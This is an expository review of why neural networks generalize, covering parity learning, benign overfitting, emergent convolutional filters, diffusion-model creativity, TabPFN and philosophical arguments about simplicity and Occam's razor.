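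Later work has narrowed the result. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that ordinary stochastic gradient descent does learn parities that depend on only a few bits, with close to the least computation that researchers think possible. For k relevant bits out of n, that computation grows as a power of n, and the power increases with k. If the power is k itself, three relevant bits out of 50 take on the order of 100,000 steps and ten take about 10^17. Gaussian elimination is much faster when all the labels are correct, but researchers believe that once a few are wrong, other methods need about as much computation as gradient descent.

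How hard parity is to learn also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) analyses a case where some examples come from a non-uniform distribution. The first step of gradient descent then changes the weights on the relevant bits much more than the other weights. This supports Poggio's argument that parity is hard partly because the usual version of the task is so evenly balanced.

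The network's design can also remove the difficulty of learning parities. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity on a network specially designed to carry out Gaussian elimination. It also points out that the usual theory of hardness covers an unknown parity, not one fixed in advance, such as the parity of all n bits. In practice the parity of all n bits is no easier to learn, and the paper studies it for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Any proof that a single fixed function is hard to learn has to depend on the network and the algorithm, so parity is hard because of a mismatch with ordinary networks rather than a property of parity alone.

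### Fitting noise

A network can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) studied when this happens for linear predictors. It assumed that each input has a few important coordinates and a very large number of others. Gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution, which uses the extra coordinates to fit the noise in each training label. These adjustments barely affect the prediction for a new example, because its extra coordinates point in a direction almost unrelated to those of the training examples.

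The important weights may still be wrong. For one important coordinate x with label y, Shamir showed that its weight approaches

w = E[xy/r²] / E[x²/r²],

where E stands for an average over the data and r is the length of the vector of extra coordinates. The best weight is E[xy]/E[x²]. The two agree if the average label really is a linear function of x, and otherwise usually differ.

In one of his examples, y is e^x, x is spread evenly around zero, and the extra coordinates make r² approximately equal to y. Then xy/r² is approximately x, whose average is zero, so the predictor ignores x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the best weight on x is about 1.10, and the predictor's squared error is about 29% higher than the best linear predictor's. The extra coordinates have the structure that makes fitting noise harmless in other problems, but here the smallest-norm solution is the wrong one. Sterkenburg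 and colleagues point out more generally that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function, such as a low norm, with good generalization.

Shamir also gives a broader argument. Suppose that for some inputs the label is 0 with probability 80% and 10 with probability 20%. The best prediction is 2 for squared error and 0 for absolute error. A linear predictor that fits every training label has zero training error by both measures, and gradient descent ends at the same smallest-norm solution in both cases. That solution's predictions for new inputs can't be close to both 2 and 0, so if fitting the noise is harmless by one measure, it must be harmful by the other.

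Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument shows that no bias suits every problem. It does so by comparing two ordinary problems with the same training data, whereas the theorems average over all possible targets. It therefore supports the claim that the bias must match the problem, but it doesn't show how often real problems suit a bias towards simple functions.

Errors in the output matter less in classification than in regression, because a moderately wrong number can still have the right sign and so give the right class. Shamir proved that when a linear boundary would separate the classes perfectly without noise, fitting some wrong labels is harmless for almost any distribution of the important coordinates. For certain symmetric distributions, this holds at any noise level that leaves the labels informative. These theorems cover linear predictors with far more dimensions than examples.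 They are consistent with the behaviour of deep image classifiers but don't prove anything about those networks.

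## Can a network acquire its bias from the data?

When a network's bias doesn't suit a problem, an engineer can choose a different network, but sometimes training supplies the missing bias. A wide enough fully connected network can represent the local filters that designers build into convolutional networks. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, note that fully connected networks trained to classify images learn these filters only with special techniques, such as removing weights. They constructed a task on which a fully connected network learns local filters without these techniques.

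### Learning local filters

The inputs are artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. To make one, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a smooth random pattern z from a Gaussian distribution in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on how far apart they are. They then calculated each pixel as

x = ψ(g·z) / Z(g),

where ψ is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, g is a number called the gain, and Z(g) keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain, ψ is almost a straight line, so the image stays close to Gaussian. With a large gain, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, and the image consists of light and dark patches with sharp edges. The network had to separate two classes of image, whose correlations extended over about 2.8 and 5.6 pixels.

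A network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached an accuracy above 98%. About half of the units developed local filters, with large weights only in a small region of the image, and the others developed wave patterns that covered the whole image. The researchers measured how local a filter is by Σw⁴/(Σw²)², where w are the unit's weights. The measure is 1/784 for equal weights on all 784 pixels and 1/20 for equal weights on only 20 pixels.

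The local filters were spread over the whole input. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they covered it evenly and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data. The network had therefore learned both locality and a form of weight sharing, in which separate units apply similar filters in different places. The architecture can't have specified which pixels are neighbours, because a fully connected network learns equally well when the pixels of every input are shuffled in the same way.

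In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images in each class with Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between every pair of pixels. The network was only slightly less accurate, but all its filters became waves and none became local. Local filters therefore require images whose statistics are the same everywhere and that have structure beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels, such as sharp edges.

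A simplified model with a single unit shows why. During training, its weights change on average according to

change in w = a·Cw + b·ΔT(w, w, w).

The matrix C contains the correlations between pairs of pixels. ΔT contains the part of the correlations among four pixels that the pairwise correlations don't explain, and it is zero for Gaussian images. The C term alone drives the weights towards a few waves. The ΔT term concentrates the weights in one region, more strongly as the gain rises. When the researchers deleted the ΔT term but kept the sharp-edged images, the weights didn't become local at any gain.

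Whether the local filters form also depends on the learner. A network of purely linear layers responds only to averages and pairwise correlations, so it can't learn the structure that produces them. The process also needs a lot of data, which may be one reason why the same filters don't appear when fully connected networks train on photographs. The one-dimensional version, which had 100 inputs, used 10 million examples, 200 times the number of training images in CIFAR10.

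### Why a perfect image generator would copy its training set

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to each image, and a network called a denoiser learns to recover the original by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and uses the denoiser to remove the noise a little at a time.

For a finite training set, a formula gives the denoiser with the lowest possible training error. It outputs an average of the training images, in which image xᵢ has a weight proportional to

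exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²),

where y is the noisy image and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that the squared distances from y to two training images are 50 and 60. With σ² = 10, the weights are 62% and 38%. With σ² = 1, they are 99.3% and 0.7%. As the noise falls towards zero, only the nearest image remains, so this denoiser can only generate copies of training images.

A diffusion model generates new images only if its denoiser fails to reach the lowest possible training error, whereas the puzzle about classifiers is that they generalize despite fitting their training data perfectly.

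### Faces, disks and scrambled faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues studied this failure in a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. When trained on 100 images or fewer, the network reproduced them. With 1,000, it generated distorted versions of them. With 100,000, its error on new images matched its training error. The researchers then trained two copies of the network on separate sets of 100,000 faces and started both from the same noise. The two models generated nearly identical images that didn't resemble any in their training sets, although they generated different faces from a few starting points.

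Limited capacity probably explains part of this. If each pixel is one number, 1,000 images contain 6.4 million numbers, close to the number of parameters, and 100,000 images contain 640 million. But a network that can't store its training images could fail in many ways, so limited capacity doesn't explain why both copies ended up with the same realistic faces.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute this to the network's bias. They split the denoiser's effect on an image into separate patterns, each of which it keeps or suppresses. The patterns it kept were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. They call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They also trained the network on artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which such patterns are known to be close to optimal. As the noise decreased, the network's error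 fell at nearly the best possible rate.

If the network is biased towards these waves, it should use them even where they don't help. The researchers tested this on images of a single disk. Five numbers describe each image completely: two for the disk's position and one each for its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. When the noise is slight, an ideal denoiser keeps only five patterns, one for each way the image can vary. The remaining error is 5σ², compared with 6,400σ² in the noisy image. The network found the five patterns, but it also kept unnecessary waves along the disk's edge and in the background, and kept more of them as the noise decreased.

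In another test, the researchers scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for each one. An ideal denoiser would do as well as before, because it could unscramble the pixels, remove the noise and scramble them again. The network did much worse, but when they unscrambled the patterns it had kept, they again found waves that followed the features of the face, though the waves were noisier. Neighbouring pixels in the scrambled images came from unrelated parts of the face, so the network's local filters can't have produced this arrangement by themselves, and it must have come from the images.

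### Deriving the images from the network's design

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) uses two properties of a convolutional model's design to derive the images it generates. The first is locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation symmetry, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output, because the network applies the same filters everywhere.

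They derived the denoiser with the lowest training error among those with both properties. Its formula resembles the copying denoiser's but compares patches instead of whole images. For each pixel, it averages the central pixels of all training patches, giving more weight to patches that resemble the noisy one around that pixel. Different parts of an image can then come to match patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches. Translation symmetry alone would allow only shifted copies of the training images.

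If the training set contains one black image and one white image, and the patches measure 3 by 3 pixels, the model can generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel has the same colour as the majority of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule, but stripes one pixel thick don't. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size, even though the model was trained on only two.

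The theory doesn't predict the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks and found that it shrinks during generation, to less than about five pixels near the end. They then gave their formula and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the images pixel by pixel. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are too small to show how many legs the rest of the image contains.

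The formula was less accurate for a U-Net with attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of an image. The formula's median r² on CIFAR10 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying denoiser. The network with attention often seemed to turn part of the mosaic into a recognizable object.

### Deriving locality from the images

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes from the images. They object that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size, that U-Nets can generally draw on the whole image, and that transformers generate new images without any built-in preference for neighbouring pixels.

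Their argument starts from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the noisy image into the principal components of the training set, which are the independent patterns along which the training images vary. It then multiplies each component by

λ² / (λ² + σ²),

where λ² is the variance of the training images along that component. With σ² = 1, a component with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its strength, and one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 1%. In varied photographs, the components are approximately waves, and the broad ones have the most variance. Keeping the broad waves and suppressing the fine ones replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The filter is therefore local, although the only restriction on it was that it had to be linear.

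The same reasoning explains why the patches shrink during generation. As the noise falls, finer waves pass through the filter, so each pixel depends on a smaller neighbourhood. Given the power law Ruderman and Bialek measured in photographs, halving the noise level σ lets through waves about twice as fine, which should roughly halve the neighbourhood's width.

Lukoianov and colleagues compared these predictions with trained networks. On CIFAR10, each output pixel depended mostly on nearby ones. On a set of centred faces, the dependence followed correlations between distant features, such as the two eyes. In the most direct test, the researchers kept the same network and edited the training images too slightly for a viewer to notice. They could make the trained model's output pixels depend on distant pixels in whatever pattern they chose.

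The Wiener filter also predicted a trained U-Net's outputs better than all the recent formulas based on the copying denoiser. Lukoianov and colleagues replaced the measured square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with their calculated patterns, and the modified formula matched the U-Net better than any other they tested. They accept that the architecture affects image quality but conclude that its "primary role is to capture locality patterns inherent in the data".

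### Do these results conflict?

The two groups disagree about what determines which input pixels affect each output pixel. The experiment with edited images favours Lukoianov and colleagues, at least for networks that can draw on the whole image. Some of Kamb and Ganguli's results also support their view. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could use at most a 17 by 17 region of a 32 by 32 image, so its design forced it to be local. Their U-Net could use the whole image. On digits, clothing and CIFAR10, a formula that lets patches move predicted the U-Net's output best. On faces, where eyes and mouths appear in similar places, a formula that keeps each patch in its original position predicted it better. The same design thus acquired different biases from different images. The architecture limits which patterns a network can learn, and the images largely determine which of them it learns.

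But image statistics can't explain why a network doesn't copy. The Wiener filter and the copying denoiser come from the same training images, and they differ only because the Wiener filter has to be linear. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) shows that a model with a linear denoiser always generates images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of its training set. It would therefore generate the same images from any two datasets that share these statistics, however different they look.

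Levine and Weiss also trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces, then started each of them from the same noise.

| Version of the U-Net | Images generated |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three stages of shrinking | Fairly realistic, and different from the training images |
| Four stages | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two stages | Highly distorted |
| Fewer channels (filters per layer) | Blurred |
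| Filters wrap around the image's edges | Facial features out of place |

The number of stages changes how much of the input each output pixel can draw on, but the last two versions can draw on as much as the standard one, so locality can't be the only part of the design that matters. Fully connected denoisers, which have no built-in locality, also don't always copy. One with 1,000 units in its hidden layers reproduced the 1,000 training images, while narrower ones generated new but less detailed faces. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality nor image statistics is a sufficient explanation, and that a model succeeds only if the bias of its architecture closely matches the true distribution of images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' model was between copying and generalizing at 1,000 training images, so the differences between designs might be smaller with more data.

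Transformers can generate good images with little built-in spatial bias. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a diffusion transformer has no explicit spatial bias, learns all its spatial structure from data, and can match or surpass a U-Net. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of a bias towards waves in convolutional U-Nets but not in transformers, so this bias can't be necessary for generating good images. However, the diffusion transformer works on images compressed by a convolutional network, so some locality is still built in. *DiP* (2025) applied a transformer directly to pixels and found that it learned the overall layout but reproduced fine texture poorly. Adding a component with a local bias improved the detail and sped up training.

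### A bias learned from simulated tables

Researchers can also train a network on artificial data that they have designed to give it a particular bias. TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, works this way. Hollmann and colleagues published a widely used version in 2025. Its training has four steps:

1. The designers define a family of structural causal models, which are systems in which some variables influence others. For example, age might affect income, which in turn affects whether someone repays a loan.
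2. They pick a model at random, use it to generate a table and hide some of the labels.
3. The network receives the table as input and adjusts its weights to predict the hidden labels.
4. They repeat this with a new table each time, about 130 million times according to *TabClustPFN* (2026).

After this, the weights stay fixed. Users supply their own labelled rows as part of the input, and the network predicts labels for new rows (*Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, 2026).

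The ideal prediction for a new row x, given a labelled table D, is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ.

Here π is a possible process behind the table, and p(π | D) is its probability given the labelled rows. The network learns to approximate this average because no other prediction does better on average across the simulated tables. Suppose the label depends on the sign of the first column in 90% of simulated tables and on the sign of the second column in the rest. If a small table fits both rules and they disagree about a new row, the best prediction gives the first rule's answer a probability of 90%. If the designers had reversed the proportions, the same network would have learned to give it 10%. In either case, one more labelled row on which the rules disagree would show which rule generated the table.

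The simulated tables in the first version of TabPFN included "a bias towards simple and causal explanations for the data", according to *TabPFN* (2022). A network's preference for simple functions can therefore come from the designers' choice of simulated data as well as from the parameter–function map.

Hollmann and colleagues claim that the 2025 version of TabPFN clearly outperforms all earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows, the size at which Grinsztajn and colleagues found that trees beat ordinary networks. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) reports that it sometimes also beats LASSO, a linear method that favours few non-zero weights, even on data that satisfy LASSO's assumptions. So the weakness of ordinary networks on tables is not inherent to neural networks. But *Fast and Accurate Zero-Training Classification for Tabular Engineering Data* (2024) points out that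 the method relies on real tables resembling the simulated ones.

### What has to be there before the data

A learned bias is still subject to the no-free-lunch theorems, because the initial network and the data that gave it the bias together form a larger learner. TabPFN acquired a useful bias only because its simulated tables had structure. If their labels had been random, it would have learned only to guess.

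The network also needs a bias of its own to benefit from that structure, because it could in principle memorize the simulated tables instead of learning a method that works on new ones. We therefore still have to explain why networks generalize, now to new tables rather than to new examples. Similarly, Ingrosso and Goldt's network needed non-linear units to respond to edges, and a denoiser needs some restriction that keeps it from copying. These requirements are much less specific than a preference for nearby pixels, but no amount of training data can replace them.

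More specific preferences, such as which pixels belong together, can come from either the designer or the data, depending largely on how much data there is. A convolutional network has local filters built in, whereas Ingrosso and Goldt's network learned them from millions of examples. A built-in preference reduces the number of examples needed if it suits the data but does harm if it doesn't, as the scrambled faces showed. A network can't learn what tables are usually like from a single table with a few hundred rows, so TabPFN learns this beforehand from simulated tables.

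## Why should the world suit the bias that networks have?

Networks generalize when their bias suits the data, and on photographs, text and many scientific measurements it does. Nothing guarantees this, since most possible labellings of a set of photographs contain no pattern that any learner could find. A common explanation for the match is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues argued in August 2026 that this advice rests on a theorem in classical learning theory, but only on an assumption in recent explanations of deep learning.

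### The missing theorem

In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of functions. A class is simple if it has little capacity to fit arbitrary labels. For a finite class H and m training examples, the link with generalization is short enough to write down. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every function in the class is within

√(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m)

of its error on new examples. For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 2.3 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't assume a simple world. If none of the 1,000 functions suits the task, they will all have high training errors, and the user will notice. It doesn't require simple functions either, since 1,000 enormous lookup tables filled in at random give the same 2.3 points.

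Recent accounts apply the word "simple" to single functions instead. Sterkenburg and colleagues break the argument into three steps:

1. Many functions fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure has an implicit preference among them.
2. The preferred functions have a small norm, vary smoothly or have short descriptions, so they are simple.
3. Simple functions predict well.

Mikhail Belkin, for example, recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data and calls this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Experiments and some mathematics support the first two steps, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the third. They think the name "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar rule of method. They add that one could call almost any preference a preference for simplicity, because every preference narrows down the possibilities.

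Bounds based on the norm of the trained weights apply to the whole class of functions that the norm picks out, and they are usually vacuous for networks that fit their data perfectly. Compression bounds apply to single networks, but they are tight only if the task suits the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues justify this condition by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is the assumption in question. Chatterjee and Sudijono's theorem openly makes a similar assumption, that a short program produced the labels.

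The objection applies to the claim that simplicity alone explains why real targets suit a network. It does not undermine the Boolean experiments, because they show directly which targets suit a network.

### Why simplicity depends on the language

The number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity. A classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx) has only one parameter, α. When α is π, both 0.1 and 0.01 get a plus. With 11π, only 0.01 does, with 101π only 0.1 does, and with 111π neither does. The same method can produce every labeling of any number of suitably chosen points, so this family has an infinite VC dimension. Straight lines in a plane have three parameters but a VC dimension of only 3.

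Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid this problem, because it allows every possible program. The invariance theorem states how far that is true. Let K_A(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in a general-purpose programming language A, and K_B(x) the same for a language B. Then there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

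The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in language A that reads and runs B programs. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with A and B swapped gives the bound in the other direction.

An interpreter of a few thousand bits makes no practical difference if the shortest program for an object has a billion bits, but with a small dataset it can change what a learner concludes. Suppose a learner must sort pictures of circles and squares, each red or blue. The shape determines the label, but the colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Language A has a built-in command for colour, language B has one for shape, and defining the missing command takes 300 bits in either. As in Marty and colleagues' theory, the learner picks the rule that gives the shortest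 total message, and correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.47 bits per picture.

| Pictures | Language | Bits with the colour rule | Bits with the shape rule | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 20 + 47 = 67 | 320 | Colour |
| 100 | B | 320 + 47 = 367 | 20 | Shape |
| 1,000 | A | 20 + 469 = 489 | 320 | Shape |
| 1,000 | B | 320 + 469 = 789 | 20 | Shape |

With 100 pictures, the learner's choice of rule depends entirely on its language. A learner that uses language A needs about 640 pictures before it switches to the right rule. If the colour agreed with the label every time, neither rule would need corrections, and learners using the two languages would choose different rules however many pictures they saw.

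Functions of seven bits are an extreme case. Writing out all the outputs takes only 128 bits, so in a language with a short print command no function has a complexity much above 128. A constant of 300 bits is larger than this range, so two languages could rank any two of these functions in opposite orders without contradicting the theorem. Only a few functions are simple in any language, but they may be different functions in different languages.

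A network's prior acts like its own language for describing functions. Two repeating patterns in Mingard's five-bit experiment have equally short descriptions, but one never appeared in 100 million random networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the bias. To explain the match, we have to say why real targets are simple in the sense that networks favour.

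### Is the world simple?

The most direct answer is that nature is simple. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen, 2022) defends a similar principle, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, other things being equal. Chen starts from a problem like that of choosing among functions that fit the same data. If F = ma accounts for all our observations so far, so does a law that agrees with it until tomorrow and then replaces m with a complicated polynomial in m.

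The traditional reason for rejecting the second law is that nature is uniform. Chen argues that this principle is either false or empty. If it means that the contents of the world are uniform, it is false, because the core of the sun is very different from the surface of the Earth. If it means that one law holds everywhere and always, it doesn't rule out the second law, because the change is part of that law. He concludes that induction instead needs the laws to be reasonably simple.

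Chen's principle is about which propositions are laws, because simplicity can't be a general guide to truth. A proposition that allows everything Einstein's equation for gravity allows, plus a few arbitrary extra universes, is more complicated than the equation. But it is true whenever the equation is true, so it can't be less probable. It can still be less likely to be a law, since a true statement need not be a law. Similarly, enlarging a class of functions can't make it less likely to contain the right one, so the size of a network's class doesn't count against it.

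The principle is seriously limited as an explanation of the match because Chen proposes it as a rule about what to believe. *Laws of Physics* (2023) describes it as "not justified by anything else", and Chen argues that without such a rule we would have no grounds for rejecting laws like the one that changes tomorrow. This may be a good reason to expect simple laws, but it doesn't explain why the laws are simple, and Chen says there is no a priori reason why they must be.

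Chen also accepts that simplicity is vague. It can mean few adjustable parameters, short axioms, a short program or unified concepts, and these can conflict. He thinks that agreement on clear cases is enough for physics, but such agreement doesn't tell us whether an image labelling is simple in the sense that networks favour. Abrahão and Arroyo (2023), in *Nomic realism, simplicity, and the simplicity bubble effect*, argue against simplicity as the only intrinsic criterion for belief in laws, using competing interpretations of quantum theory as their example. Chen's view allows for this, because he counts simplicity as one guide among several, another being how much a law tells us about the world.

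Simple laws may still produce complex data. Chen's own example is an imagined universe in which matter fills exactly the points of the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number c is in the set, start from zero, then repeatedly square the result and add c. If the results grow without limit, c is not in the set. For c = −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 is in the set. For c = 1, they run 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing, so 1 isn't. The law of this universe fits on one line, but the boundary of the set shows new detail at every magnification.

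He uses this universe to show that a simple law needn't have recognizable symmetries in space or time. The example also shows why simple physics isn't enough to explain the success of networks. Near the boundary, tiny changes in c can change the answer, so a network would have to learn a target that has a short program but varies abruptly. Parity is hard for the same reason. A world with simple laws could contain mostly tasks like this. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick go further by appealing to locality and symmetry, which are particular kinds of simplicity that a network can use.

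### From the success of networks to the structure of nature

In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a commentary on the Boolean experiments, Ard Louis reasons from the success of networks to the structure of the world. A colleague had shown him a convolutional network, trained on fluid-flow data, that greatly sped up complex simulations. The network had enough parameters to fit its training data in countless ways that violate the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, yet it performed remarkably well. Louis says there are many such examples, and infers that the network's exponential bias towards simple functions "must mirror something deep about the structure of the natural world".

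Part of this inference is safe. If the labels in a two-class task were random, a network would have only about one chance in seven billion of getting at least 600 of 1,000 new examples right. Success like this is therefore overwhelming evidence that the target has some structure the network can use.

The success of networks is much weaker evidence about nature as a whole. People choose which problems to try networks on, often because they expect a pattern. We can't tell from a list of successes how many other problems networks would have failed on, and ordinary networks have trouble with tabular data and modular arithmetic. Success also shows only that a target is simple in the network's sense. The fluid-flow network would work well if the flow varied smoothly and each point depended mainly on its surroundings, even if the equations had no short description.

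Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection. They allow that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but point out that an explanation would have to go the other way, from the world's simplicity to the success. We would be using the success to support the claim, and then the claim to explain the success.

It can be reasonable to infer an explanation from the thing it explains. A doctor infers measles from a rash, and the measles explains the rash. The diagnosis works as an explanation because it has further consequences, such as antibodies that a blood test can detect. If "the world is simple" means only that networks succeed in it, the claim has no further consequences and doesn't explain why they succeed.

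The claim that the world's structure suits networks' bias becomes useful when someone measures that structure without using a network. Ruderman and Bialek found a power law in the statistics of photographs this way in the 1990s, but those statistics don't explain the labels. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the CIFAR10 labels, but they used a trained network to do it, so their result isn't independent evidence that those labels are simple.

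### Simplicity in evolved forms

Louis also notes that the bias in networks has the same mathematical form as a bias in evolution. This suggests a common cause for the match. Networks and some natural processes both turn random inputs into outputs, and may favour simple outputs for the same reason.

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation for why so many protein complexes, clusters of proteins that bind together, are symmetric. It starts from the idea behind the simplicity bound, that random programs mostly print simple outputs. A monkey typing at random on a 50-key typewriter has one chance in about 10^1699 of typing a particular string of 1,000 characters, but one in about 10^36 of typing a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. Mutations likewise change the genetic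 instructions for a form rather than the form itself, so forms with short instructions, such as symmetric ones, should arise more often.

They tested this idea with a model in which square tiles stick together to make shapes. A genome describes up to 16 kinds of tile and determines which edges bind. The simulated evolution favoured shapes made of 16 tiles. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes belong to the two most symmetric groups, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Natural selection couldn't have caused this preference, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit. When they drew 100 million genomes at random, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those from the evolutionary runs.

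Natural molecules show a similar pattern. In a database of 34,287 protein complexes, the most common arrangements of six proteins need few different kinds of binding surface. RNA strands of 30 letters can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural strands contained only 17,603 of those shapes. A shape's frequency in that database had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Among the patterns found by sampling the 156 parameters of a model of the yeast cell cycle, the natural cycle was both the simplest and the most common.

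Johnston and colleagues compare this with neural networks, where training tends to find the functions that random parameters produce most often. They caution that the close numerical agreement between proteins and tiles is probably due partly to chance, and that traits influenced by many genes may show little bias. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a simplified computer model of how bodies develop, but predicts that clear evidence from real development will be harder to find.

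The parallel gives a mechanism for simplicity in nature that doesn't depend on simple laws. But it concerns objects, whereas a network has to learn relationships. A protein complex may be symmetric even if the rule that connects its genetic sequence to its function is complicated. The measures of complexity also differ in part. Johnston and colleagues use a Lempel–Ziv measure for RNA and the yeast cell cycle, as the Boolean network experiments do, but count kinds of binding surface for proteins and tile shapes. Two systems can obey the same exponential formula and still favour different outputs, because an output that is simple in one system's language may be complex in the other's. The formula also sets only an upper limit on how common an output is, so an output that is simple in both languages can be common in one system and rare in the other.

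### People make the datasets

Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of the simplicity comes from the way people collect data. Researchers decide what to record, how to standardize it and which categories to use. In CIFAR10, for example, every image has the same small size and belongs to one of ten familiar classes. The network receives only raw colour values, so nobody adds patterns by hand. They suggest that collecting and sorting the data somehow leaves simple patterns in them, which a machine can then find by trying out many patterns.

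Batterman and Woodward make a related point about labels. An image's class could depend on the exact brightness of each pixel relative to others chosen arbitrarily. To a person, such images would look like noise, so they wouldn't end up in a dataset of recognizable things. When people supply the labels, the network has to learn distinctions that human vision can already make.

This explanation works best for labelled photographs. It is weaker for text from the internet, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge, because people gather such text in bulk and do little to construct it. It is weaker still for fluid flow, where the right answer depends on physics and not on human categories.

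Even for photographs, the explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why human vision suits the world. Human vision must also suit it, since people learn to recognize dogs they have never seen before. And curation doesn't always make data simpler. For example, Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded datasets from their benchmark of tables if a linear model did nearly as well as more flexible ones.

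### Regularities of particular domains

One can look for regularities in a single domain instead of claiming that the whole world is simple. Batterman and Woodward do this for images, attributing the success of networks to correlations among pixels and to power laws. They stress that there is "nothing a priori" about these facts. They also hold that the datasets contain these regularities because the world does, so in their account data collection explains less of the networks' success.

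Batterman and Woodward have a reason to expect similar structure beyond photographs. In materials science, the large-scale behaviour of a substance often depends on patterns at an intermediate scale, far above single atoms. Suppose a block consists of equally thick layers of two materials, with heat conductivities of 1 and 100. The block's conductivity is 50.5 along the layers and about 2 across them. The proportions are the same in both directions, so the difference must come from how the materials are arranged. Batterman and Woodward compare pixels to atoms and the label "dog" to the behaviour of the whole block. On this view, networks succeed by finding patterns at the scales in between.

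As evidence that networks take on the structure of their data, they cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who studied the weight matrices of large networks during training. At first, the eigenvalues of each matrix multiplied by its transpose had the distribution one would expect if the weights were random. By the end, the distribution was heavy-tailed, with many more large values, as is typical of strongly correlated systems. Some of the match may therefore arise during training, as it did for the local filters that fully connected networks learned from images with sharp edges. The eigenvalues alone don't show that the weights contain the same correlations as the photographs.

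These explanations are easier to test than a claim about the whole world, because a researcher can measure a domain's regularities and then remove them. They are also less ambitious. Sterkenburg and colleagues call them a retreat from a general principle of simplicity to a piecemeal study of which biases suit which domains, and doubt that Batterman and Woodward would describe the structure of images as simplicity. A piecemeal account also has to explain why similar networks work in so many domains. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the power laws extend beyond images. If these laws do extend further, part of the answer may be that different domains share the same kind of structure.

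### Designs and problems that survived

Part of the match may come from trial and error. Engineers have tried many architectures, activation functions and training procedures, and they keep the ones that work. If only one design in 100 suited a task, someone who tried 300 designs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. People also select the problems, since they keep using networks where they succeed and turn to other methods where they don't.

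The evidence that engineers adapted networks' bias to their data is indirect. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions and found little improvement on ReLUs for classifying images, but clear gains for tabular data and arithmetic. We would expect this if engineers had refined their designs mainly on images, but also if ReLUs suited images by luck.

Trial and error can't be the whole explanation. If a task has random labels, trying a million designs would almost certainly not produce one that gets 600 out of 1,000 new examples right, and a design that did so by luck would fail on the next 1,000. So selection can only work if the tasks already have structure. Selection also doesn't explain the broad bias towards simple outputs, since Dingle and colleagues found it in RNA folding, which no engineer designed. It better explains specific preferences, such as local filters and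 max-pooling, which account for some of the differences between networks.

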